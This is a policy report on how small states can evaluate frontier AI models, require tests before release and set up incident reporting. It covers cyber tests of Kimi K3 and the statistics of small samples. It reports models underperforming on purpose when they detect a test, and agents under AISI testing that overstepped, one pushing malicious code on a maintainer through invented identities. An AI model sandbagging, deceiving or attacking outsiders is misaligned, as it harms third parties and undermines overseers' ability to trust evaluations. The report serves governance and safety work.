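*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of access to a model. With black-box access, testers send requests and read the replies, sometimes along with the model's written reasoning. Grey-box access also gives them a limited view of the model's internals, such as the probability it gives to each possible next word, and lets them retrain the model on their own examples. White-box access lets them inspect and alter all the model's internal signals.

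To estimate how often a model gives a dangerous answer, a black-box tester has to ask the same question many times and count. A tester who can see the model's output probabilities gets a steadier estimate from fewer samples. Briefly retraining the model can also bring out an ability that it has but does not normally display.

Developers have given outside testers little access or time. The EU's Code of Practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but outside testers of Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. Charnock and colleagues found no developer that had allowed more than 20 days, and no outside evaluator that had tried white-box methods on a closed model. They relied on public information from before late January 2026, so private arrangements may be more generous. They write that testers given three weeks or less can usually find only obvious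 weaknesses, because there is no time to design new tests or repeat those that failed.

Some evaluators also get much more access and information from developers than others. OpenAI and Anthropic have given AISI and CAISI several versions of their safety filters, with details of how the filters work and where they are weak. OpenAI told METR, a non-profit evaluator, that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. This was useful, but METR could not verify it.

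A new institute in Wellington should expect to wait behind all of these for access to closed models, and to start with the publicly available service. It can test open-weight models without anyone's permission, and with white-box access, which AISI has apparently not had to a closed model. At one byte per parameter, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters fill 2.8 terabytes of memory, so the institute would have to rent a cluster of specialised processors to run it.

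### One evaluation in full: Kimi K3

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on 23 July, a week after Moonshot AI released the model and four days before the weights were due. UK AISI and CAISI ran only some of their cyber tests because of how the model was hosted. Both of the main tests already existed, so the institutes did not need to build anything new.

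The first, ExploitBench, supplied the 41 browser flaws on which Kimi K3 scored 32 percent. Carnegie Mellon University developed it around V8, the component of Chrome that runs JavaScript. The benchmark awards credit in stages, from reproducing a crash up to running any code the attacker chooses. Kimi K3 never reached the top stage.

Kimi K3's results on these tasks are strong evidence that it trails the best closed models in one skill. But all 41 flaws are in the same piece of software, and a model could be better or worse at attacking a hospital's records system. UK AISI and CAISI based Kimi K3's overall cyber rating on this benchmark alone, and they warn that this makes the rating less certain than those of other models.

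The second test was The Last Ones, a simulated company network with about twenty machines. The model starts with a foothold inside the network and has to steal data from a protected database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the attack as 32 steps grouped into nine milestones, so a model earns credit for partial progress. The institutes estimate that a human expert would need about 20 hours, though AISI's earlier study put it at 14. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes.

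Kimi K3 finished once in ten attempts. Four closed models had already finished, and the two most reliable did so six and seven times. Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open-weight model at cyberattacks.

The test network is easier to attack than a well-run real one. Nobody defends it, there is no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers made sure that a way through exists. UK AISI and CAISI therefore limit their conclusion to "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems", which many clinics and town councils run.

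### What ten attempts can show

One success in ten suggests a success rate of 10 percent, but luck plays a large part in so few attempts. The usual way to express this is an exact 95 percent interval, which contains every rate *p* that is reasonably compatible with the result. At the lower end, a model would manage one or more successes in ten only 2.5 percent of the time:

1 − (1 − *p*)^10 = 0.025, which gives *p* ≈ 0.3 percent.

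At the upper end, it would manage one or none only 2.5 percent of the time:

(1 − *p*)^10 + 10*p*(1 − *p*)^9 = 0.025, which gives *p* ≈ 44.5 percent.

| Result | Exact 95 percent interval for the true success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 of 10 (Kimi K3) | 0.3 to 45 percent |
| 6 of 10 (a leading closed model) | 26 to 88 percent |
| 7 of 10 (the other leading closed model) | 35 to 93 percent |
| 10 of 100 (hypothetical) | 5 to 18 percent |

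An attacker using Kimi K3 might therefore need about 400 attempts on average for one success, or only two or three. A defence ministry would want to know which, but ten attempts are too few to determine that.

They cannot firmly rank the models by completed attacks either. If two models were equally good, a split as uneven as one against six would still occur about 6 percent of the time. The case that Kimi K3 trails the leaders depends more on its lower average number of steps and its failure to run code of its choice in any of the exploit tasks. Tech Jacks Solutions reports that Mythos finished The Last Ones in three of ten attempts in April and six of ten in May, but a difference that large would arise by chance more than a third of the time even if the model had not changed.

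Failed tests can mislead more than successful ones. A model with a true success rate of 10 percent on an attack will fail ten times in a row about 35 percent of the time. An institute that saw ten failures and reported that the model could not complete the attack would be making a serious mistake.

The interval covers only chance variation, not the effect of the tools and instructions the testers gave the model or the limit on tokens. In AISI's study of seven models, raising the token limit from 10 million to 100 million improved results by up to 59 percent, and the improvement showed no sign of levelling off. Another institute with a lower limit could test the same model and honestly report a lower figure.

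### Models that recognise a test

A model can also do badly on a test on purpose. The Australian research centre ADM+S points to experiments in which AI systems detected that they were being tested and underperformed. A model can also behave better when tested than it would in use. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, raised this concern about the low rates of deception it measured in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

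This makes a completed attack stronger evidence than a failed attack or good behavior. A completed attack shows that the model is capable of it, whatever the model believed about its surroundings, but when a model fails or behaves well, testers still have to ask whether it would do the same elsewhere.

Testers can look for deliberate underperformance by reading the model's written reasoning, retraining it to bring out abilities it holds back, or searching its internal signals. A small institute is unlikely to get enough access to a closed model for the last two methods, but it can practise both on open-weight models. It can also compare test results with records of how the same model behaves when doing real work in the government's own offices. I don't expect that comparison to catch rare or carefully hidden behaviour.

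### Tests that harm outsiders

On 28 July 2026, AISI discovered the unsanctioned actions by agents it was testing, after its security team noticed unusual data leaving one of its systems. In the most serious case, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to press a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI stopped the tests within about an hour of the discovery and has found no resulting harm, but the behaviour had started three days earlier, on 25 July.

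The challenge ran 122 times across seven models, and agents overstepped in ten runs. Nine of the ten involved Mythos 5, which overstepped in about one in five of its 43 runs. The tested models had their misuse filters off, and the public could not use them in that form. AISI urges caution in interpreting so few events under such unusual conditions. It does not yet know when the agent understood that its targets were real.

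AISI's own choices contributed. Its staff had left internet access open so that agents could download tools, and had not revisited that decision as models grew more capable. Errors in the instructions led some agents to conclude that the task had no permitted solution. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and the tests had no live monitoring. AISI has since begun adding tighter network controls and live monitoring, and it now checks that each task can be solved in the intended way.

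AISI is among the best-staffed evaluation bodies in the world, yet it took three days to notice the accident. A team of five would probably do worse. It should keep tests offline by default, which is easiest with open-weight models on its own machines. It should also decide in advance who can stop a test at night and who will warn the people affected. A small state's institute could also lose the developer access it had spent years negotiating after an accident of this kind.

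### Passing the results on

A test result is useful only if it reaches someone who can act on it. The developer needs the details to fix the model. Banks and power companies mostly need to know what attackers can now do and how soon to prepare. The public version should leave out the full test records because, as Charnock and colleagues point out, they can contain hazardous information or expose weak points in the safeguards.

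Governments have handled this step unevenly. After Anthropic and OpenAI released models with much stronger hacking abilities in spring 2026, American financial authorities called bank chiefs to a hurried meeting. Weeks later, the agency that protects the country's critical infrastructure still lacked access to Mythos, according to IFP. Britain has a more regular process. *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes a government cyber centre that is trying out frontier models for defending public bodies, with AISI's evaluations as part of the background.

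Most institutes can only report what they find. Schwab and colleagues studied twenty jurisdictions and found that governments had set up almost every evaluation body without the power to act on its findings.

### Runs, people or access

Tests seem cheap to run, since the National Cyber Security Centre puts the cost at about £65 an attempt. Woodward and Rogoyski report that, in the same tests, the best model of early 2026 completed nearly six times as many steps as the best model eighteen months earlier. The models did worst at reverse engineering, where they had little training data, and at managing several processes at once. They were also noisy, so an alert defender could have spotted them fairly easily.

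These figures closely match those in AISI's study of The Last Ones, where the average rose from 1.7 steps to 9.8 over the same eighteen months, so both probably describe the same tests. If so, the £65 covers only the model's tokens. AISI later put the cost of a 100-million-token run at about $85 on Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 on GLM-5.2 and $1.19 on DeepSeek V4-Pro. One of the best Opus runs took around ten hours (Bowley, 2026, *AI "Watershed Moment" or expensive pen tester?*), but an institute can start many runs at once.

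Staff cost far more than test runs. IFP allows about $350,000 a year for each technical post at CAISI, including overheads, which would pay for more than 4,000 runs at $85 each. A hundred runs, enough to narrow Kimi K3's interval to roughly the width shown in the last row of the table above, would cost $8,500. IFP sets compute at 8 percent of its allowance for staff and overheads.

Much of the staff time goes into reading hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning to see whether it solved a problem properly, stumbled on the answer or failed because the question was faulty. Similarly, when AISI used models to look for weaknesses in its own systems, the tokens for the whole project cost under £1,000, but its most experienced engineers had to sort the important reports from the noise.

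Runs become expensive at the frontier. Bowley notes that Mythos cost five times as much per token as Opus 4.6, which implies roughly $400 for the same run. A hundred runs with ten times the tokens each would cost more than a technical post. AISI warned in July that cheaper tests can understate a model's abilities and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). A small institute can limit the cost by running many cheap attempts first and saving large token budgets for models that come close to succeeding.

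For closed models, access is scarcer than either, because no budget guarantees it. For open-weight models the shortage is of people.

### What the budgets have bought

DSIT, the British science ministry, gave AISI £66 million for 2025/26 and plans to give it £60 million a year until 2029/30. Australia announced its institute in November 2025. Parliament of Australia's *Table Request from Canavan to Secretary DISR* lists A$29.8 million for it over four years, then A$7.9 million a year. Dudley-Nicholson reported in *AI on a budget* that only A$3.5 million fell in the first year, and gave a Canadian figure of C$50 million over five years. In the United States, CAISI has about $15 million a year, from a $10 million appropriation and half of a $10 million loan spread over two years.

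| Body | Approximate annual budget in US dollars | Per inhabitant |
|---|---|---|
| AISI (United Kingdom) | $86 million | $1.25 |
| CAISI (United States) | $15 million | 4 cents |
| Canadian institute | $7 million | 17 cents |
| Australian institute | $5 million | 20 cents |

An Australian member of parliament argued in Pearls and Irritations' *Supercharging our AI Safety Institute now could make all the difference* that Britain's AISI gets early access to models because it has sixteen times Australia's funding. AISI was able to test Mythos, but Australia did not get the chance. The funding ratio was correct for the 2025/26 budget and falls to about fifteen under British funding plans.

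Money only partly explains why American developers submit models to AISI before release. They also submit them to CAISI, which has less than a fifth of AISI's budget, because it belongs to the government that regulates them. AISI started early, hired people the developers respect, and can offer them useful findings in return. Australia could match AISI's spending and still wait a long time for the same access.

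CAISI's record is more encouraging for a smaller state. In late 2025 it tested Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model, on cyber, software, science and mathematics, having already tested a DeepSeek model. It did this on a budget that IFP and others consider far too small for an American institute. IFP wants $26 million for a limited version and $84 million for a full one, and *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026) calls for at least $100 million. Those sums would pay for duties that a small country does not have, such as leading international standards and tracking the competition with China.

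New Zealand has no such institute. If it spent as much per person as Australia does, it would have about $1 million a year, enough for three technical posts at IFP's prices. Britain's spending per person would pay for about eighteen, before compute and contractors. Salaries are lower in New Zealand than in Washington, so the money would probably pay for somewhat more posts in both cases.

### Build, hire or share

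Building an institute gives a state officials who understand the subject and can advise quickly when something goes wrong. Open Forum's *Time for an Australian AI safety institute?*, written before Australia had one, argues that states have used security dependence as a bargaining chip elsewhere and could do the same with AI expertise. That is a good reason for a state to have some staff of its own, but not to try to repeat all of AISI's work. AISI publishes much of that work, including Inspect, its free software for running evaluations.

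A new institute also has to keep rebuilding its tests, because a test no longer distinguishes between models once they all pass it. IFP suggests that tests can run for many years before they need major updates, so a government could hire most of its engineers at the start. That estimate looks far too optimistic for cyber tests. No public model had finished The Last Ones, a cyber test, by March 2026, but by July the strongest did so more often than not.

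Hiring a private evaluator is quicker and avoids creating permanent posts. American bills would license such firms to check developers, but the developers would pay them, and Sexton warns that this could turn the firms into rubber stamps. A government that pays for the work removes the most obvious conflict of interest, although it should still ask whether the firm also sells to the developer. The contractor will need the developer's permission to test anything beyond the publicly available service, and it may not be able to see classified information. The ministry also needs someone who can write the contract and recognise when ten test runs are too few.

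Sharing a testing body spreads the cost and gives its members a larger market to bargain with. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend pooled regional capability as one part of a strategy for small and middle powers. Estonia already has something like it through the EU's AI Office. Other small states would have to agree on whose systems to test first, who may see the results and which member is responsible for an accident. I expect access to the results to cause the most trouble, because a serious finding about a country's power grid would also show others how to attack it.

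For a country of a few million people, a few permanent testers inside an existing agency and a share in a larger body seem the best use of the money. New Zealand has organisations that might host the testers. In Science Media Centre's *Should NZ copy Australia's 'Office of AI'?*, Alistair Knott of Victoria University of Wellington points to the government's central digital agency and to a national centre of AI expertise that is being set up. Knott has an interest, as a member of a group applying for related funding. The testers could begin by running other institutes' published tests on open-weight models offline.

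## Requiring tests before a model is released or used

A government's testers may find that a model can break into hospital networks and still have no power to act. Their findings have consequences only if a law, contract or licence ties a decision to them. The strictest such requirement is a release gate, which bars a developer from offering a model, or an agency from starting to use it, until the model has passed a test.

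Few governments have anything like a requirement to test AI models before they are released or used. Schwab and colleagues found 136 provisions on evaluating or verifying general-purpose AI in sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions they studied. The other four, Peru, South Africa, Switzerland and Taiwan, have none. Only six of the provisions are in binding law, and two of those do not require anyone to carry out a test or check. Ninety provisions rely on self-assessment, in which an organisation checks its own model or product. Thirty allow assessment by an independent third party, some of them only as an alternative to self-assessment. Eleven jurisdictions have a public evaluation body, but only the EU's AI Office can act on what it finds.

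### What follows a bad result

The European Union makes the developer responsible for testing. Article 55 of the AI Act requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to evaluate it, including by adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model do harm. The provider may do all the evaluation itself and does not need the AI Office's approval before release. After a bad result, the provider must reduce the risk. If it plays the result down, Articles 91 to 93 allow the AI Office to demand documents, run its own evaluation and have the model restricted or withdrawn. These powers can take a dangerous model off the market, but probably after people have started using it.

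In Britain, Japan and Canada, the state does the testing and developers take part by agreement. AISI has no statutory mandate and can test only the models that companies choose to submit. When a result is bad, it can tell the developer and publish its findings, but the developer decides whether to change anything. Canada plans to expand its institute, but a Canadian expert told Schwab and colleagues that the country's voluntary code carries little weight because the major frontier developers have not signed it.

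Singapore and India publish test methods that nobody has to apply. Singapore's AI Verify toolkit names specific technical attacks to try on a model, which few government toolkits do. A company can skip the tests, and if it gets a bad result, it can fix the problem or ignore it. The one firm commitment is the Singaporean government's promise, in its 2023 strategy, to test frontier models itself. In India, a committee has proposed adversarial testing and independent audits for AI in finance, but its proposals are not yet rules. Small states can still copy the published methods into their own contracts for free.

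Australia and the Emirates rely on bodies with existing powers to enforce their AI requirements, though those powers usually don't extend to the developer. New South Wales, an Australian state of more than eight million people, issued a circular making its 2026 AI assessment framework mandatory for its own agencies. Agencies must ask whether a system would resist being shut down and whether it shows signs of deception, collusion or self-preservation. A bad answer can stop an agency's project, but the developer can still sell the same model to others. The Dubai International Financial Centre, a free zone with its own laws, uses its data protection commissioner's existing powers to accredit the firms that certify AI systems. A system that fails gets no certificate. Elsewhere in the Emirates, a bank that ignores the central bank's guidance on AI suppliers risks its licence. In all these cases,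 the only consequence of a bad result for the developer is a lost sale.

Schwab and colleagues conclude that countries outside the EU lack authority, not the ability to test. That is a fair description of Britain, but New Zealand lacks both. It could acquire the authority sooner, because passing a law takes less time than building a team of testers.

### Whether Korea makes developers test

No jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on a model developer, as Schwab and colleagues state in their abstract. Their chapter on evaluation contradicts this by wrongly counting Article 30 of the Korean act as such a duty.

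Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT (2026) gives Article 30 of the country's AI law the English title "Support for verification and certification of AI safety and trustworthiness". ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025) also describes the article as support for voluntary certification, especially for smaller firms, but notes an "obligation for high-impact AI". That obligation is weak, because a provider can comply by showing some effort, even if it fails to get a certificate. *Korea's New AI Law*, by Lee-Makiyama, Parc and Lozano, quotes it as a duty to "endeavour to obtain inspection and certification in advance". The paper cites Article 31, which covers transparency, but the words fit Article 30. The duty also depends on how an AI system is used, in fields such as hiring or medical devices, and does not single out frontier models.

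There is also no obvious penalty for making no effort to get certified. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act*, the ministry can investigate suspected breaches of the rules on labelling, on safety measures for models above the compute threshold and on high-impact AI, but certification is not on that list. *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (Park, 2026) reports that a trade group representing Microsoft, OpenAI and others asked the government in 2025 not to make outside certification compulsory.

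Article 32 comes much closer to a testing duty. In Park's translation, the developer of a system above the compute threshold must identify, assess and mitigate risks throughout the system's lifecycle and submit the results to the minister. A developer could hardly do that without testing, but the article doesn't specify a test, who must run it or what result counts as failing. The minister can set the methods by public notice, so Korea could make testing mandatory under Article 32 without amending the act. A state that copies the Korean act should require testing in the statute itself rather than rely on a later notice.

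Without Article 30, the EU's Article 55 is the only one of the 136 provisions that makes a model developer test by law.

### Japan's check before public use

A government can always set conditions for what it buys. Korea's act directs public agencies to prioritize high-impact products that have gone through an impact assessment. Japan's 2026 guideline on buying and using generative AI in government goes further by requiring suppliers to complete check sheets on conformity and testing. The agency must also verify a system before putting it into service, and again after a major update to the underlying model.

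Suppose a pension agency wants an assistant that answers questions about entitlements. The supplier is probably a local firm that has built its product on a foreign model. It can answer the check sheet's questions about its own product, such as where it stores personal data, but it needs the developer's help with questions about the model. Before launch, the agency runs the assistant on 500 past enquiries and tries to make it reveal other people's records. Twenty answers contain errors that would cost a pensioner money, so the agency refuses to launch until the supplier fixes them. Eight months later, the developer replaces the model, and the agency runs the same enquiries again.

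The agency in this example can refuse the product, but it can't make the developer repair the model or stop a private pension firm from buying it. Schwab and colleagues' Japanese expert compared ministry guidance of this kind to the screening of telecommunications suppliers on national-security grounds, where everyone understood which supplier the guidance was aimed at although it named none. Such guidance works where companies are used to deferring to a ministry, which may not be true of a reseller of American software in Wellington.

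New Zealand would do better to put the check into its contracts. Each contract should require notice before the model changes, time to test the new version, and a right to leave without penalty if that version fails. The supplier may not be able to promise that the old version will stay available in the meantime, because the developer decides when to retire it, so the agency needs staff who can take over the enquiries for a few weeks. None of this needs a new statute, and a central purchasing office can do the check once on behalf of all agencies.

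### Drafting a release gate

Purchasing rules do not cover the models that citizens and companies buy for themselves. A state that wants those models tested before they are released or used has to require it by law.

| Element | Draft rule |
|---|---|
| Models covered | Every model under the state's frontier duties, in each version the developer will offer in the country |
| Dangers tested | Help with cyberattacks, help with biological or chemical weapons, escape from human control, and any danger the minister adds by regulation |
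| Tester | The developer tests and files the full results in confidence. The evaluation body may repeat any test or hire someone to do so |
| Failing score | The minister sets one for each danger by regulation, with the number of attempts and the tools allowed |
| Deadline | The developer files its results and opens access 20 working days before release |
| Late tester | The body may take one extension of ten working days, with written reasons. The developer may then release the model, but a missed deadline is not a pass |
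| Power to restrict | After a failure, the minister may impose conditions, limit the model to approved customers or suspend it, before or after release. The developer may appeal |

The failing score is the hardest part of a testing rule to write, because the sixteen kinds of test or check in Schwab and colleagues' study rarely have one. Ability alone is a poor criterion, because a rule that failed every model able to complete a simulated intrusion would also keep the strongest models from the people defending the country's networks.

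A two-step test avoids this. Testers first measure what the model can do with its safeguards off. If it crosses the capability threshold, they switch the safeguards on and try to get round them, and the model fails if they succeed too often. Testers have to judge an open-weight model on the first step alone, because anyone who downloads it can remove its safeguards.

The regulation must also set the number of attempts, or a developer could pass by making very few. If a single completed attack is enough to fail the test, testers need about 3/*p* attempts to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one success from a model whose true success rate is *p*. That is about 30 attempts for a model that succeeds one time in ten, and about 300 for one that succeeds one time in a hundred. With only 30 attempts, a model that succeeds one time in a hundred would show no success about 74 percent of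 the time. A minister therefore has to decide which success rate is intolerable before anyone can set the number of attempts.

ITIF wants Korea to replace its paperwork duties for high-impact AI with requirements to meet measurable outcomes. Each ministry would set the outcomes for its own sector, and testing would follow protocols from a national standards institute. This would work well for a hiring tool, because a ministry can count its errors, but it would be harder to apply to the use of AI to develop weapons, where the tolerable number of successful attempts is close to zero and publishing a test could be dangerous.

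The minister will have to update the scores often, and developers will know more about the tests than the ministry does. The blueprint for US federal legislation that OpenAI published in June 2026 has the same weakness. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, an Institute for Security and Technology commentary on the blueprint, Khan (2026) warns that a body which keeps revising its own standards is always open to influence from the most technically capable party before it. For binding requirements, Khan wants public consultation and a reasoned basis for each change. A small country should insist on both, since the developer's staff may be the only specialists who take part.

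#### Who gains when the tester is late

OpenAI's blueprint would have CAISI evaluate every frontier model before release. But CAISI could not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead. Khan objects that this safeguard works only to the extent that CAISI can keep up. An understaffed agency will miss deadlines, which favours the developer each time. A developer that is slow to grant access might even benefit from the delay it causes.

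The problem would be worse in a country with three testers, where two large models arriving in the same month would overwhelm them. The draft rule should therefore pause the testing deadline while the developer has not supplied access or documents. If the state is at fault for the delay, the developer may release the model, but the testing body can still finish its test and the minister keeps all powers to act on the result.

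The opposite default, barring a model's release until testers have finished, gives developers a strong reason to cooperate. Eight days after OpenAI's blueprint appeared, Anthropic proposed something closer to this, with the government able to block or reverse the release of a model that fails. That could work in the United States, but in a country of five million it would more likely leave the public waiting for months while three testers worked through a queue, and developers might release their models there last or not at all.

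#### Who tests, and when the rule starts

The blueprint also assumes a market of private assessors that does not yet exist. Khan points out that there are only about five frontier laboratories, so a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent. The Kenyan and Nigerian bills would instead have a regulator accredit private auditors. A small country may not have enough work to keep even one auditing firm in business.

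The draft leaves most of the testing to developers. This saves money, but they may leave out inconvenient results. Under OpenAI's blueprint, the yearly audit would check whether a company had followed its own safety framework. Khan notes that this would not reveal whether the company's public report was complete or what it had blacked out, and suggests filing an unredacted copy with a regulator. The draft adopts this idea and adds the right to repeat any test. Even a few repeat tests, chosen without warning, would make it risky for developers to file only flattering results.

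Khan's other main concern is the order in which requirements take effect. The blueprint depends on methods that do not exist yet, particularly for measuring loss of human control, and it leaves "severe risk" undefined. A law that brought every testing and filing requirement into force at once would have the same fault. A small state should start with the duty to file documents, for which the EU and California already provide templates, and then add cyber tests, because usable ones are public. The minister should not bring the loss-of-control requirement into force until a meaningful test exists.

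### Relying on tests done abroad

Most of the testing that protects a small state will take place in other countries. A law requiring tests before release could accept specified foreign tests, using Article 34(3) of Korea's act as a drafting model. Under that article, an operator that has already taken measures the decree defines as equivalent counts as having met the duties for high-impact AI.

The best tests for a smaller state to use are those whose reports specify the version of the model, the number of attempts, the tools and token limit, and whether the safeguards were on. The British and American assessment of Kimi K3 gives most of this information, and an official in Estonia or New Zealand can read it and judge how far to trust it. A state could also use the documents that a developer files with the EU's AI Office, if the state's law entitles it to copies.

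The American early-access framework is much harder to recognise. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary arrangement that gives the US government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The full 30 days would include 20 to 22 working days, just enough to meet the 20 in the EU's Code of Practice, but the access period could also be much shorter. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but in the same month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models, and OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes the result as licensing in practice. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

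When a model is released after this process, other governments learn only that US officials did not block it. They don't learn which dangers the testers looked for, how many attempts they made, or whether officials allowed the release despite poor results. US officials also weigh American interests, so they might accept a weakness that hardly matters to American hospitals but matters a great deal to a country where every hospital runs the same outdated records system.

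Even when a foreign test is published, the version of the model sold locally may have different safeguards from the one tested, and the testers will rarely have covered the local language or infrastructure.

A small state should also treat foreign test results differently depending on whether the model passed, because a completed attack is stronger evidence than a failed one. If a competent foreign body shows that a model can complete an attack, the state should accept that result immediately. It should still run its own test on a model that passed abroad, but a shorter one. This is one-sided, and developers will complain about it, but wrongly accepting a pass could do far more damage than repeating a test.

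### Models in use before release

A test required only before release does not cover a model that its developer is already using. Companies use new models internally before releasing them, and some of the events that worry governments, such as the Hugging Face break-in, happen during that use or during testing.

Korea's act might cover more than most. Article 32 applies to a system's entire lifecycle, and Lee-Makiyama and colleagues note that the act does not exempt testing before a product reaches the market. But the act applies only to some conduct abroad, which will usually exclude a model that a California company uses only internally.

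A smaller state can at least ask afterwards how the developer used the model internally. The filing for the gate could include how long the developer used it, for what, and any case in which it acted outside its instructions. This information comes too late to prevent the first accident, but it may affect whether the country allows the model into its hospitals. The state would still see little of the danger from AI that speeds up the development of further AI, because this happens mainly inside the laboratories. OpenAI's blueprint gives this danger great weight, and Khan notes that there is no agreed way to measure it.

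### Updates after the test

A test result applies only to one version of a model, with one set of safeguards and tools. The developer can change any of these the following week. Even if the model stays the same, a larger token limit alone can improve results. A pass for Claude Fable is likewise weak evidence about the risk from Claude Mythos, the version with looser safeguards.

Japan requires a new check after a "major" update, which leaves room for argument about what is major. A clearer rule would list the changes a developer must report: new or retrained weights, looser safeguards, new tools, a much larger token limit, or release to customers who could not use the model before. A small institute would struggle to repeat the full test after every reported change, so it could run a short fixed set of tests each time and repeat the full test only if the scores moved by more than a set amount.

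ITIF would put most of the effort into testing AI systems already in use. It wants Korea to drop the compute threshold and have its safety institute test such systems in high-impact sectors, monitor failures and publish its findings. This is a good idea, and it suits a small state because the hospital or bank using the system is under its jurisdiction. But it can't replace testing before use for the gravest dangers, where even one failure may be unacceptable.

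### Dangers nobody tested for

Test lists cover only the risks people already fear, and they often omit even those. Of the 136 provisions that Schwab and colleagues found, only four call for testing whether a system can be stopped or overridden, and three of those are in New South Wales. Two call for measuring how much a model adds to what a person could already do. In most countries, a model could pass every test and still be dangerous because it can't be stopped or because it helps people do harm they couldn't do without it.

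Governments cannot set a failing score for a danger that nobody has thought of, so they should be able to restrict a model even if it has not failed a test. An accident abroad, a warning from a foreign institute or the developer's own disclosure should be enough for a temporary order. To keep officials from using this power against a company they dislike, the order could lapse after 30 days unless the evaluation body has confirmed the danger or published reasons for needing more time.

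## Setting up incident reporting

A government can restrict a model after an accident abroad only if it hears about the accident. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI told the EU's AI Office, but it had no comparable duty to tell Canada or Switzerland, where people also use Hugging Face.

A reporting duty requires someone to tell a public authority about incidents. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) gives the EU's version two main purposes, early warning and accountability. A warning has to come quickly, even if facts are missing, while accountability requires a full record that may take months to assemble, so it makes sense to require a short first report and a longer one later.

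### The four elements of a duty

Schwab and colleagues break a reporting duty into four elements: an addressee who receives the report, a trigger for the duty, a deadline, and a consequence for not reporting. Across twenty jurisdictions, they found 27 provisions that impose or recommend some form of reporting and confirmed 78 cases where no such rule exists. Only three of the 27 provisions state both a deadline and a consequence. Two of those are in EU law, and the third covers Brazilian courts. Ten jurisdictions have no reporting duty of their own.

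Suppose an AI agent wipes a hospital's booking system. If the law does not say who receives incident reports, the developer might tell the hospital, the police or only its own lawyers, and no official has to read a report. A recipient that the government has only promised to set up is little better, and six of the 27 provisions commit a government to a reporting system or set of rules that does not operate yet.

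If the law doesn't state which incidents must be reported, the developer decides for itself whether losing a hospital's booking system is serious enough to report. Two provisions in the study call for reporting procedures without stating which incidents they cover. Even the EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident, quoted by DLA Piper (2025), is open to dispute. It covers death or serious harm to health, "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure, breaches of obligations that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. If a hospital restored its bookings in two days, a developer's lawyers could argue that the disruption was not irreversible.

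If a provision sets no deadline, the developer can finish its own investigation before reporting and still not be late. Only six of the 27 provisions set their own deadline in hours or days. A company may also see only the disadvantages of reporting if there is no consequence for failing to do so. Under Korea's voluntary guidelines, banks and other financial companies should immediately report any AI incident that could threaten the financial system, but there is no penalty if they don't. In all, 19 of the 27 provisions state no consequence.

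### Existing rules compared

| Rule | Who reports, and to whom | Trigger | First report due | If nobody reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Provider of a model with systemic risk, to the AI Office | Serious incident | "Without undue delay" | Fine of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk system, usually to a national authority | Serious incident | 15 days, but 10 for a death and 2 for the most disruptive cases | Administrative fine |
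| EU Code of Practice | Companies that signed it, to the AI Office | Serious incident under Article 55 | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | No penalty of its own, but Article 55 still applies |
| India, cyber agency guidelines | Organisations other than model providers, to the national cyber agency | Cyber incident, including AI-assisted exploitation | 6 hours | None stated |
| Brazil, resolution on courts | Courts, to another state body | Adverse event involving generative AI | 72 hours | Corrective action |
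| Korea, draft safety notice | Operators above the compute threshold, to the government | Serious incident | Reportedly 7 days | Not settled |
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developer, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours to an appropriate authority if death or serious injury is imminent | Civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation |

The rules with the shortest reporting periods, in India and Brazil, do not bind the company that built the model. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction that Schwab and colleagues studied has a reporting duty in force that binds the developer. Korea's draft would create one, but it was still out for consultation in the summer of 2026 and its terms may change. The two producer states have gone further than most smaller ones. According to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose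 AI* (2025), only China and the EU had reporting mandates for general-purpose AI by July 2025. California and New York have since passed their own.

Under California's definition, quoted in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026), the theft of a frontier model's weights counts as a reportable incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. New York's law uses the same definition. When a developer discovers such a theft, it cannot yet know whether anyone will be killed or injured as a result.

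In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) identify reporting duties that depend on confirmed harm as a common design fault. The developer sees the dangerous event but cannot see the harm, which happens elsewhere, so the duty may never apply. In California's law they found only one trigger that works without confirmed harm, for a model that deceives its developer to get around controls. They also question the law's thresholds for catastrophe, which are more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or over $1 billion in property damage. A billion dollars is about 2 percent of Estonia's annual economic output, so copying that figure would exclude events that Estonians would regard as national disasters.

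### A model clause

A smaller state could put the duty in four short paragraphs:

> 1. A developer covered by this Act must report every event in paragraph 2 to the Incident Office, wherever it happens, including during testing and internal use.
>
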